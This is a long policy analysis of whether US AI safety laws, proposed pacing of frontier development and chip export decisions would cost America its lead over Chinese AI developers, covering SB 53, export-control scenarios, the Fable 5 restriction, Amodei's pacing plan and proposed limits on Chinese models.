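Fixed costs are harder on smaller companies. The heavier duties in California and New York begin at $500 million in revenue, and a $25 million cost would be 5% of that. Stricter rules without an exemption for smaller developers could protect established companies from competition. That would be harmful, but it would affect the American lead only slowly, because the lead currently depends on a few very large developers.

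The tenfold compute advantage is also uncertain. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) puts the US advantage in AI supercomputers at fivefold. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. If safety rules cost 1 or 2%, the differences between these estimates matter little.

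The cost of safety rules would matter more if China pooled its chips. Each country's compute is split among many companies, so no American developer can use all of America's. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a single Chinese project uses 10% of the world's compute and the leading American project uses 15–20%. The American project then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, and a rule that added 50–100% to its costs would erase that advantage. China would find it hard to build a project of that size, which by Epoch AI's figures would need nearly every AI chip in the country. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that each of America's technology giants has a larger number of advanced chips than all of its Chinese competitors combined.

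Opponents of regulation also worry that light rules lead to heavy ones. Alexander considers a case in which his estimate is ten times too low and ten such rules are adopted. Ten rules that each add 10% would double training costs, or multiply them by 2.6 if the increases compound. The US advantage would then fall from tenfold to fivefold, or to about fourfold with compounding, and he accepts that costs on this scale could decide a close race. This is a good reason to count the cost of each new rule, but a weaker reason to reject the first one, since legislators can stop before the tenth.

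There has been little time to measure what the laws cost. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents, but regulators could not enforce these duties until August 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Any measurement would also have to separate what a law adds from what companies would have spent anyway. American companies that sell in Europe must follow the AI Act whatever Congress does, so a similar American law would add less than the full cost of complying with it.

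Graylin and Rosenwasser, who favour regulation, concede that Europe's shortage of frontier companies shows the risks of too much regulation and too little venture capital. Older European rules may well have contributed to the shortage. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models can't have caused it, because they began only in August 2025, when Europe was already far behind.

American results since January are a rough test of whether SB 53 slowed developers. Ahmed reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index grew from 12 points in October 2026 to 18 later in the autumn, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The gap depends on who has released a model most recently, and chip rules and defences against distillation also changed during the year. But if SB 53 slowed American developers at all, the effect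 was too small to stand out.

Companies sometimes accept larger costs voluntarily. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's new measures against distillation may cost it 5–7% of its revenue. The measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although the company warns that the effect may not last. Revenue and training costs aren't directly comparable, but a developer that can give up that much revenue to slow its competitors can probably afford to publish a safety framework.

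Some safety rules could even extend the American lead. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but it doesn't set a standard of protection, so the benefit depends on what companies do. Verifying the location of chips looks more promising. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, though the true figure could be less than half or more than twice that. At the median estimate, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute. Without them, the American advantage in compute would have been about one and a half times as large, enough to offset a rule that added 50% to training costs. Location checks could make it harder to smuggle in more chips, but they wouldn't bring back those already in China.

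### Rules on everyday uses

Alexander thinks that rules on how people use AI are a bigger threat to American competitiveness than safety rules for developers. His example is the Colorado AI Act of 2024. As passed, it required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess every year whether their systems might discriminate, notify everyone a decision might affect, and let people appeal. A small clinic may decide that AI isn't worth the paperwork, while a developer with billions of dollars can absorb the fixed cost that safety rules add to each new model.

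In his view, Chinese leaders accept that their models will lag for about ten years while the country learns to make better chips. He thinks they hope to win by putting slightly weaker models into factories, drones and public services sooner. An American model that is six months ahead gives a hospital no advantage if it takes the hospital a year longer to adopt. Graylin and Rosenwasser also expect national success to depend on how widely and safely AI spreads through the economy.

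This argument is plausible, but Alexander doesn't estimate how much such laws delay adoption. Some of them may speed it up by giving patients or customers more reason to trust the systems. The laws also apply to American and Chinese models alike, so they don't help Moonshot win an American hospital's business from OpenAI. American hospitals and manufacturers could fall behind Chinese ones, but that is a concern about productivity. It doesn't show that rules for frontier developers would make the US lose its lead in models.

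### Delays to release and delays to training

A rule that delays a model's release sets a company back less than a rule that delays its training. Suppose an American developer finishes a model in March and can't release it until June. Meanwhile, its researchers can use the model, and its data centres can start training the next one. If the developer had instead had to wait three months for permission to start training, each later model would probably be three months late as well.

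ChinaTalk argues that release delays might not change the true gap between American and Chinese models much, because Chinese developers can't distil a model that nobody outside the company can use. If distillation is worth about six months to them, and American companies hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers also have to wait six months longer for a new model to copy. The argument is weaker for progress that doesn't depend on a release. Chinese laboratories can still do their own research, pick up rumours about new methods and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, and spies can steal a model before its release.

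Long delays would also cost American companies revenue. The Carnegie Endowment points out that better products bring in money for more research and chips, so an advantage in compute can compound. But American developers can absorb some delay. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. And a customer who can't yet buy the newest American model may well stay with the previous one.

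A release delay can make the American lead look shorter than it is. Epoch AI dates models by their public release and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk adds two months because American companies often use their best models internally before selling them. If a new rule delayed American releases by another three months, the lead measured by release dates would at first shrink by three months, even though the laboratories' actual lead had not changed. People could easily mistake this for proof that regulation had let China catch up.

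The voluntary federal review that began in 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its release. If Congress made the review compulsory, the US lead in released models would shrink by a month at most. The delay wouldn't accumulate if companies kept training new models during the review, because each model would be at most 30 days late.

### What chip exports do to the lead

Decisions about which chips China can buy affect the US compute advantage far more than laws like SB 53. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress estimated how allowing Nvidia to sell its B30A chip to China would affect that advantage in 2026. It expected American companies to design chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s, Nvidia's top model, with three-quarters going to US buyers. It expected China to make the equivalent of only 167,000. Without exports or smuggling, the US would therefore add about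 31 times as much compute as China.

If China obtained 4% of American chips illegally, that alone would raise its total for the year to about 443,000 and lower the ratio considerably, to between 11 and 12, which Alexander rounds to 10. The other scenarios depend on how much Nvidia sells and on whether chip makers can raise output to meet Chinese demand. If they can't, every chip that goes to China leaves one fewer for other buyers.

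| Policy in 2026 | US advantage in added compute if output can rise | If output can't rise |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, some smuggling | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Other American chip companies also sell heavily to China | 1.6 | China ahead by a factor of 1.1 |

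A fall from 11.7 to 2.4 has the same effect on the ratio as a rule that makes training nearly five times as expensive. The comparison is a little unfair because the figures count only chips added in a single year, and each country also has the chips it bought earlier. The Institute for Progress also campaigns for tight controls, but even if it exaggerated the effect tenfold, the sales would matter far more than a 2% cost.

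The Trump administration did not choose the most permissive export options. It decided against selling Nvidia's B30A in November 2025, and reports the next month said it would allow exports of the H200, an older chip, according to an editor's note in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the US advantage in compute produced in 2026 would be 21 to 49 times, depending on the numerical precision used to measure the speed of Nvidia's newest chips, so any single ratio needs some caution.

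The effect of the H200 decision depends on how many chips China buys. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that since January 2026 exporters have been able to apply for licences if they show that the sales don't leave American customers short. But Chinese customs officials initially blocked the chips, according to TIME. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that Beijing also discouraged its laboratories from buying them in order to create demand for Chinese ones. They take this as a sign that China isn't racing to build the most capable model regardless of its other goals.

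According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress now projects that China will have compute equivalent to 4.6 million H100s in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, including smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. About 65% of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips. The United States still has roughly 16 times as much compute for training as China, so the most permissive scenarios have not come about.

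The projections include the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s in foreign data centres by the end of 2027. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, could reduce that number. It covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced compute to companies based in China. According to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, some operators will need permission to continue after February 17, 2027, and the department will decide case by case. One person familiar with the plans for Z.ai's GLM-5.5, originally due in November, said the rule could push its release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another source said Moonshot's major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. These forecasts are anonymous, and the companies may have reasons to stress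 their difficulties, but the delays they describe last months, whereas SB 53 probably delays American developers by days.

Chinese-made chips won't fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI also estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

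In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. It used satellite images of the cooling equipment to work out how much electricity the site could use, then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives the result as about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work with the same amount of electricity, though electricity isn't the main constraint. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. One site doesn't represent a whole country, but Colossus 2 is growing too, and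 Epoch AI doesn't expect the gap to close this decade.

Huawei's chips can still help indirectly, because a company that serves its users with them can keep more of its Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to run its AI models for customers, according to TechNode (2026). It has no current plans to train on them.

Some critics doubt that chip controls protect the lead at all. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the gap narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions, and that scarcity may have pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. Jin and colleagues provide some evidence of such a shift, finding that Chinese developers increased their copying of open-source language-model projects by 0.143 copies per project per week around major American policy announcements, against 0.012 for American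 developers. Chinese research also moved towards methods that save compute after the 2022 controls. These findings are associations, and they don't show that Chinese models became better than they would have been with more chips. The gap may have narrowed because smuggling, overseas rental and distillation made up for part of the shortage.

Alexander disputes the idea that scarcity helps Chinese developers. If it did, safety rules that left American companies with less compute should help those companies too, and hardly anyone who opposes chip controls believes that. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* takes the more moderate view that controls can gain time but can't decide who leads. Even so, someone who thinks every month of the lead matters has more reason to worry about exporting a few million chips than about SB 53.

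### What did the Fable 5 restriction cost?

The best evidence that American intervention can hurt American companies is the Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026. The order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. The department acted because someone might have found a way around the models' cyber safeguards. The order was the first time the US had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

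The order also affected Anthropic's staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that up to 70% of technical employees at leading American laboratories were born abroad, and conclude that such a ban keeps most of a laboratory's engineers from using its best models. The share affected is probably lower, since many people born abroad have become American citizens. But a rule that kept even a quarter of a company's engineers from using its strongest model could slow its research. SB 53 doesn't restrict engineers' access in this way.

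Foreign suppliers quickly took advantage. The day after Z.ai launched GLM-5.2, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its new Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

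Commerce had reversed its decision on Fable 5 by July 1, but Graylin and Rosenwasser believe the loss of trust will be hard to repair. That seems plausible, because a bank that has built its software around an American model now knows that Washington can remove that model without warning. An open-weight model on the bank's own servers doesn't carry that risk.

It is much less clear how many customers left. Most of the reactions came from companies with something to sell. Graylin and Rosenwasser also note that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. An order that lasted less than three weeks can't have caused eighteen months of growth. Cancelled contracts or a fall in Anthropic's foreign revenue would be better evidence of lasting harm.

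If customers did leave, the US would lose some of its lead in the AI market before it lost any in capability. Losing customers could also affect capability, because their revenue pays for chips and research. But Anthropic kept developing the series, and by late autumn Fable 5.2 was the highest-ranked public model on Artificial Analysis's index.

The episode is weak evidence against laws like SB 53, which gives California no power to take a model off the market. It is more relevant to the binding tests that Amodei supports, because officials who can block a release could repeat the mistake. They could avoid it if the law set the tests in advance, gave companies a deadline and a right of appeal, and required a decision before customers depended on the model. The 30-day federal review follows part of this approach, but President Trump had ordered it only ten days before Commerce acted against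 Fable 5, and its detailed rules weren't due until August.

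## How far could the United States slow down without being overtaken?

Testing and reporting requirements delay American developers as a side effect, probably by days. Pacing would slow them on purpose, so it is much harder to reconcile with keeping the lead. Under the best-known proposal, democracies would slow down only as far as their lead allows.

### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the proposal in September 2026. He had earlier called even a substantial slowdown untenable, arguing that authoritarian countries would keep going. Amodei gives two reasons for now wanting one. The first is that AI systems have begun to help build their own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, which has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is July's OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He wants to gain a year or two before models reach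 critical levels of capability and spend that time making them safe, without halting training.

The first step is for every frontier company to let outside evaluators work inside it. At Anthropic they would get desks, entry badges and company computers, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, except that the company could remove sensitive information. It could not remove a finding merely because it made the company look bad. Evaluators let others check that a company is keeping its promises, including any promise to slow down, but they don't slow anything down themselves.

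In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that such a deal could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which American antitrust law forbids, so Amodei wants the government to grant a waiver. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

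Until the third step succeeds, democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. Amodei therefore also wants limits on chip exports to China, better protection against model theft and measures against distillation (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

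Amodei has a large commercial interest in this debate. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and reportedly hopes for a valuation of $2 trillion. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is winning the commercial race. A limit on progress could protect whoever is ahead when it starts, and Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice developers' commercial advantage. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports embedded evaluators but says that companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. These are good reasons for someone other than Anthropic to choose and pay the evaluators,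 but they don't affect whether the American lead is long enough to allow a slowdown.

### The lead as a budget

The lead can be treated as a stock of months that the United States may spend. Take a measured lead of 6.5 months, and suppose both countries make one month of progress per month. American companies then slow to a fraction s of that pace, while Chinese companies carry on as before. The lead shrinks by 1 − s months every month, so it runs out after

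6.5/(1 − s) months.

The United States could develop AI at half speed for 13 months before being overtaken. American models would make 6.5 months of progress at the normal pace in that time, so safety researchers would gain 6.5 extra months. A gentler slowdown would last longer but gain no more time in total, and a complete halt would gain the same 6.5 months sooner.

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two by slowing AI development. If China's pace doesn't change, the United States could gain only about six months this way before Chinese developers catch up.

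The United States could slow down for longer without being overtaken if Chinese developers slowed down too. This calculation again uses the Institute for Progress's assumption that copying always recovers half of the gap that China's shortage of compute would otherwise cause. That underlying gap starts at 13 months, and when American companies drop to half speed, it shrinks by half a month every month. The measured lead shrinks by only a quarter of a month, because Chinese developers have less new American work to copy and their progress falls to three-quarters of its old pace. The lead now lasts 26 months, and safety researchers gain 13 months.

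| American pace | Lead runs out if China's pace is fixed | Lead runs out if China recovers half the gap by copying |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the old pace | After 26 months | After 52 months |
| 50% | After 13 months | After 26 months |
| Complete halt | After 6.5 months | After 13 months |
| Time gained, at any of these paces | 6.5 months | 13 months |

In this simple model, blocking distillation would not enlarge the budget, because Chinese developers have to make up 13 months by their own efforts either way. Blocking it would eventually raise the visible lead from 6.5 months to 13, but Chinese developers would then progress independently of American ones.

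Epoch AI finds that the Chinese lag has varied between four and 14 months, so a country that planned on the average could slow down by more than its lead. How far it can slow down also depends less on the measured lag than on how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier, which scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls the forward-looking gap. Nobody can observe that gap in advance. It could be longer than 6.5 months, because Chinese developers have much less compute, or shorter if AI speeds up their research.

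Recursive self-improvement is the most serious complication. If Chinese companies doubled their pace by automating research while American companies kept to half speed, a 6.5-month lead would last a little over four months. The shortage of chips makes this less likely, since automated researchers also need compute for their experiments. But someone who takes Amodei's first reason for pacing seriously can't assume that the rate of progress will stay constant.

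It is also hard to tell a company to go at half speed. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. A practical rule would probably limit inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. If 16 times as much compute is worth 13 months of progress, halving a developer's compute sets it back once, by about 3.25 months. If its compute then grows as fast as before, its capability does too, so a rule meant to slow progress for longer would have to limit how fast compute grows.

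### Does China slow down when America does?

Assuming that Chinese developers advance at a fixed pace implies that they gain nothing from new American models, which is hard to believe given how much they copy. ChinaTalk reports that MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million fraudulent exchanges with Claude that Anthropic disclosed in February, and that it concentrated on agentic coding. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of more than 151 million exchanges in three months, according to 80,000 Hours.

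ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, because followers also benefit from proven methods and cheaper training data. But a follower that relies on this will struggle to take the lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that even a company that instantly understood a competitor's innovation would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the competitor kept advancing.

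Chinese developers don't seem to expect to overtake American ones soon. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would surpass OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought China could realistically catch up in that time. Neither assumed an American slowdown, which would improve China's chances.

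There is also evidence that Chinese developers are good at developing AI themselves. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that training on a frontier model's outputs is a very efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, also sees "real innovation" in the Chinese models. GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview at writing exploits, which supports this view.

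Still, some slowing is much more plausible than none, though the amount is uncertain. The estimate that distillation recovers half the gap rests on a few experiments, such as DeepSeek's distillation of R1. *America First*, an August essay on whether the US could set the pace of global progress alone, describes its evidence for Chinese dependence as mostly "a few interesting tweets". A cautious government might plan on 6.5 months and treat anything beyond that as likely but not assured.

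### Objections from Washington and Beijing

President Trump replied to Amodei within two days, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president. He also wrote that the US is leading "by a lot", according to Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*. Even if the winner takes everything and losing is therefore intolerable, the US could slow down without losing the race as long as the slowdown was shorter than its lead. A large lead would give it more time to do so.

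The belief that the winner takes everything also makes the race harder to escape. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Two countries choose whether to race or pause, depending on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI and their uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. The model has four outcomes:

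- both countries pause;
- both race;
- both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other would cheat;
- the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up.

The larger the winner's advantage, the fewer the situations in which an agreement is rational. Amodei mainly wants to use chip controls to prevent the last outcome. In the model, however, that outcome ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when its supply of chips falls. Chip controls would still make the sprint longer, which could allow time for the follower's fear to grow.

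David Sacks told companies to "go ahead and pace the frontier" themselves and doubted that their motives were purely altruistic, according to The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as 'hoax'*. A company that slowed alone would lose ground to its American competitors, and a joint slowdown would need the antitrust waiver.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that Amodei's plan threatens both ways to win the AI race. One is to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, first. The other is to supply the open-weight model on which everyone else builds. Leavy is right about superintelligence only if the slowdown lasts longer than the American lead. The argument about open-weight models is stronger, because an evaluator inside a laboratory can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and rules built around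 that kind of control suit closed models better. But, as Leavy acknowledges, China already led in open-weight models before any American slowdown.

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits pacing AI development will eventually need China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. A researcher at Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. The foreign ministry was milder, warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*.

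As Xiang points out, the plan's measures to lengthen the US lead let the country slow down for longer on its own, but they also give China less reason to join in. Leavy and Beijing can both be partly right because they object to different parts of the plan. China might gain from the slowdown and lose from the chip controls that come with it.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts the premise they share. Bauschard agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model doesn't obviously lead to military domination, since manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh these, it isn't obvious that the US would still control it.

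Anthropic argues that the countries that lead in AI can shape its rules and norms. That is plausible for a lead of several years, but much less so for one of six months. A short lead could still matter a lot in hacking, where a few months with a better model can be enough to break into many systems, or if recursive self-improvement turns a small advantage into a large one. Outside those cases, if Bauschard is right to doubt that a few months' lead brings much lasting power, losing that lead for a while would do little harm, and the US could slow down by more than Amodei allows.

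### How large a lead would be enough?

In December 2026 Qian argued that no American lead will ever feel large enough to justify slowing down. On a visit to Washington, several people told Qian that the country should first get further ahead, through export controls and measures against distillation, and would then feel comfortable pacing AI development. None of them could say how far ahead would be enough. Amodei gives no figure either and wants the lead to be "as large as possible". Qian therefore considers "but, China" more a psychological problem than a capability problem, and expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against limiting the speed of AI.

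Some of this caution is reasonable. Estimates of the lead vary widely, and it might be hard to regain once lost, so a government would want to keep a few months in reserve. Keeping three months would let the US slow down by 3.5 months if China's pace is fixed, or by seven if Chinese developers recover half the gap by copying. It could slow down by ten if it could block distillation completely, which is the best case for getting further ahead first. But someone who wants a larger reserve whenever the lead grows will never use any of the lead to slow down. And if American companies get further ahead through recursive self-improvement, they bring on the danger that slowing down is supposed to reduce.

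Qian thinks people keep asking for more because they see Chinese strengths that benchmarks miss. Three are inputs to AI development (talent, electricity and data), and three concern what happens to models afterwards (commercialisation, open-weight use and diffusion through the economy). Qian generally replies that these strengths either matter little for frontier progress or are much smaller than people think.

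Well-known researchers have returned to China from the United States, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Qian replies that these are selected examples. Of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-trained researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Pay at Chinese laboratories is about an eighth of the American level, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. But the figure of 87 leaves out everyone who never went abroad. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of them stay there to work. Qian also says researchers prefer American laboratories partly for their compute and their view of the frontier, and a long slowdown could weaken both advantages.

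Electricity looks like a clearer Chinese advantage, since China generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian answers that China generates less per person, that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that power is useless for AI without chips. The point about chips is persuasive, but the figure per person is irrelevant, because a data centre needs spare power nearby, whatever the country's population. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020 and the US roughly 200, according to The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. If China solved its chip shortage, it could use that power quickly. It is unlikely to do so during a one-year slowdown, but the possibility matters more for a policy meant to last ten years.

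Qian gives three reasons to doubt that surveillance and control of the internet give China more data: Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of web content, platforms such as WeChat keep outsiders away from their data, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with each other. Raw data also matters less than it did. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model specific skills, will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. Post-training needs specialised data, and China's industry for producing it is young. However, Chinese developers can buy such data or collect it from American models, so they don't need a data advantage to stay close. A US slowdown would give them more time to get that data.

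The three remaining perceptions rest on a different argument, that China is already better at something else and the frontier is America's only advantage. On commercialisation, the numbers mostly support Qian. Chinese AI companies earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users. But revenue is a poor measure of companies that give their best models away, and American sales could suffer if a slowdown left customers waiting for better products.

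The case for a Chinese advantage in open-weight use is stronger. Leavy cites three billion downloads of Qwen in six months. Popularity doesn't make a model more capable, so Qian can fairly say that the downloads have little to do with the frontier. Webster replies that who leads depends on what the user wants to do. Someone who needs to run a strong model on their own servers, without the developer's permission, may find that only a Chinese one is good enough. For that user, China is already ahead, and a US slowdown could narrow the gap in quality and make open models a better choice for others too.

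Qian's reply is weakest on diffusion. Qian warns that people mistake the Chinese government's stated ambitions for achievements, and some of the evidence for a Chinese advantage is soft. The Freedom Frequency cites a survey in which 84% of Chinese people were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share, but optimism doesn't show that China uses AI more widely. Still, the people who worry about diffusion, including Astral Codex Ten, think China could win with weaker models by using them more widely, so saying that the frontier is unaffected doesn't answer them. But their worry isn't a good argument against pacing either. If widespread use matters more than having the best model, a few months at the frontier matter less, and American factories and hospitals could use a slower year to adopt the models they already have.

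## Should Washington restrict the Chinese models themselves?

If free Chinese models weaken American rules, one response is to stop Americans from using them. The Trump administration considered several ways to do this in 2026. By early December it had ordered federal agencies to remove the products of one Chinese developer, DeepSeek. Private businesses could still use any Chinese model.

People who favour restrictions often raise four different worries together: criminals may misuse the models, the models may contain hidden flaws or political bias, American companies may come to depend on a rival country, and Chinese developers may be competing unfairly. A measure that helps with one of these can be useless for another. Barring businesses from using Chinese models, for example, would protect them from the models' hidden flaws but wouldn't stop criminals from misusing the models.

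### From Kimi K3 to the DeepSeek order

The administration had already considered restrictions in 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department thought about putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List. It also drafted rules against Chinese open-weight models under its power to protect domestic supply chains. The National Security Agency and the national cyber director's office considered a public warning. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation blocked all these plans. In June 2026 the White House held off on listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, TechRadar reported.

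Kimi K3's release on July 16 revived the idea of restricting Chinese models, and by then some of its opponents had left the government. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP" and threatened sanctions. Just Security lists other measures officials floated that month, including an emergency declaration to restrict commercial dealings in Chinese models, a ban on the models in government systems, disclosure requirements, and warning letters from financial regulators.

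American companies answered within days. On July 22 the Little Tech Association, a new group of start-ups, wrote to the administration asking for what its director called "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer" (The Next Web, *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*). A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation". On July 24 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations eventually signed. The letter, which doesn't mention China, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argues that defenders need capable models too and warns against "premature restrictions".

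On the day the industry letter came out, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed an order against DeepSeek, which the department did not make public until October 19. The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's models, and to remove them from their systems. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes parallel but narrower orders from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence.

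Other steps did not restrict the models themselves. The White House's August framework for reviewing new models does not cover open ones, and a lobbyist told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". In September three security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over alleged theft of AI trade secrets. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) identifies them as a company founded by a former Google engineer, an investor in it and three related entities, so none is a major developer of open-weight models. November's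 rule on overseas data centres restricts Chinese companies' access to American chips but does not limit who may use their models.

The newest proposal is a disclosure rule. On November 18 Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The story, carried by NDTV as *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, says the aim is to discourage use of the models without imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule.

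### Who wants what, and why

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that how a company makes money is a fairly good guide to its position. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when more models are in use. Amazon and Microsoft rent out the servers. Some signers are also customers. DoorDash sends some tasks to Kimi, and SpaceX has bought the maker of Cursor, which built its coding model on Kimi.

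Start-ups worry mainly about cost. Suhail Doshi, founder of Particle, predicted that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies and force the rest to spend money on Anthropic. The start-up letter cites a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models to power their products, according to the Atlantic Council. That figure includes models from every country, and a company can usually switch to another model at some cost. Doshi's prediction is probably too pessimistic for most start-ups, though not for those whose products make money only because the model is nearly free.

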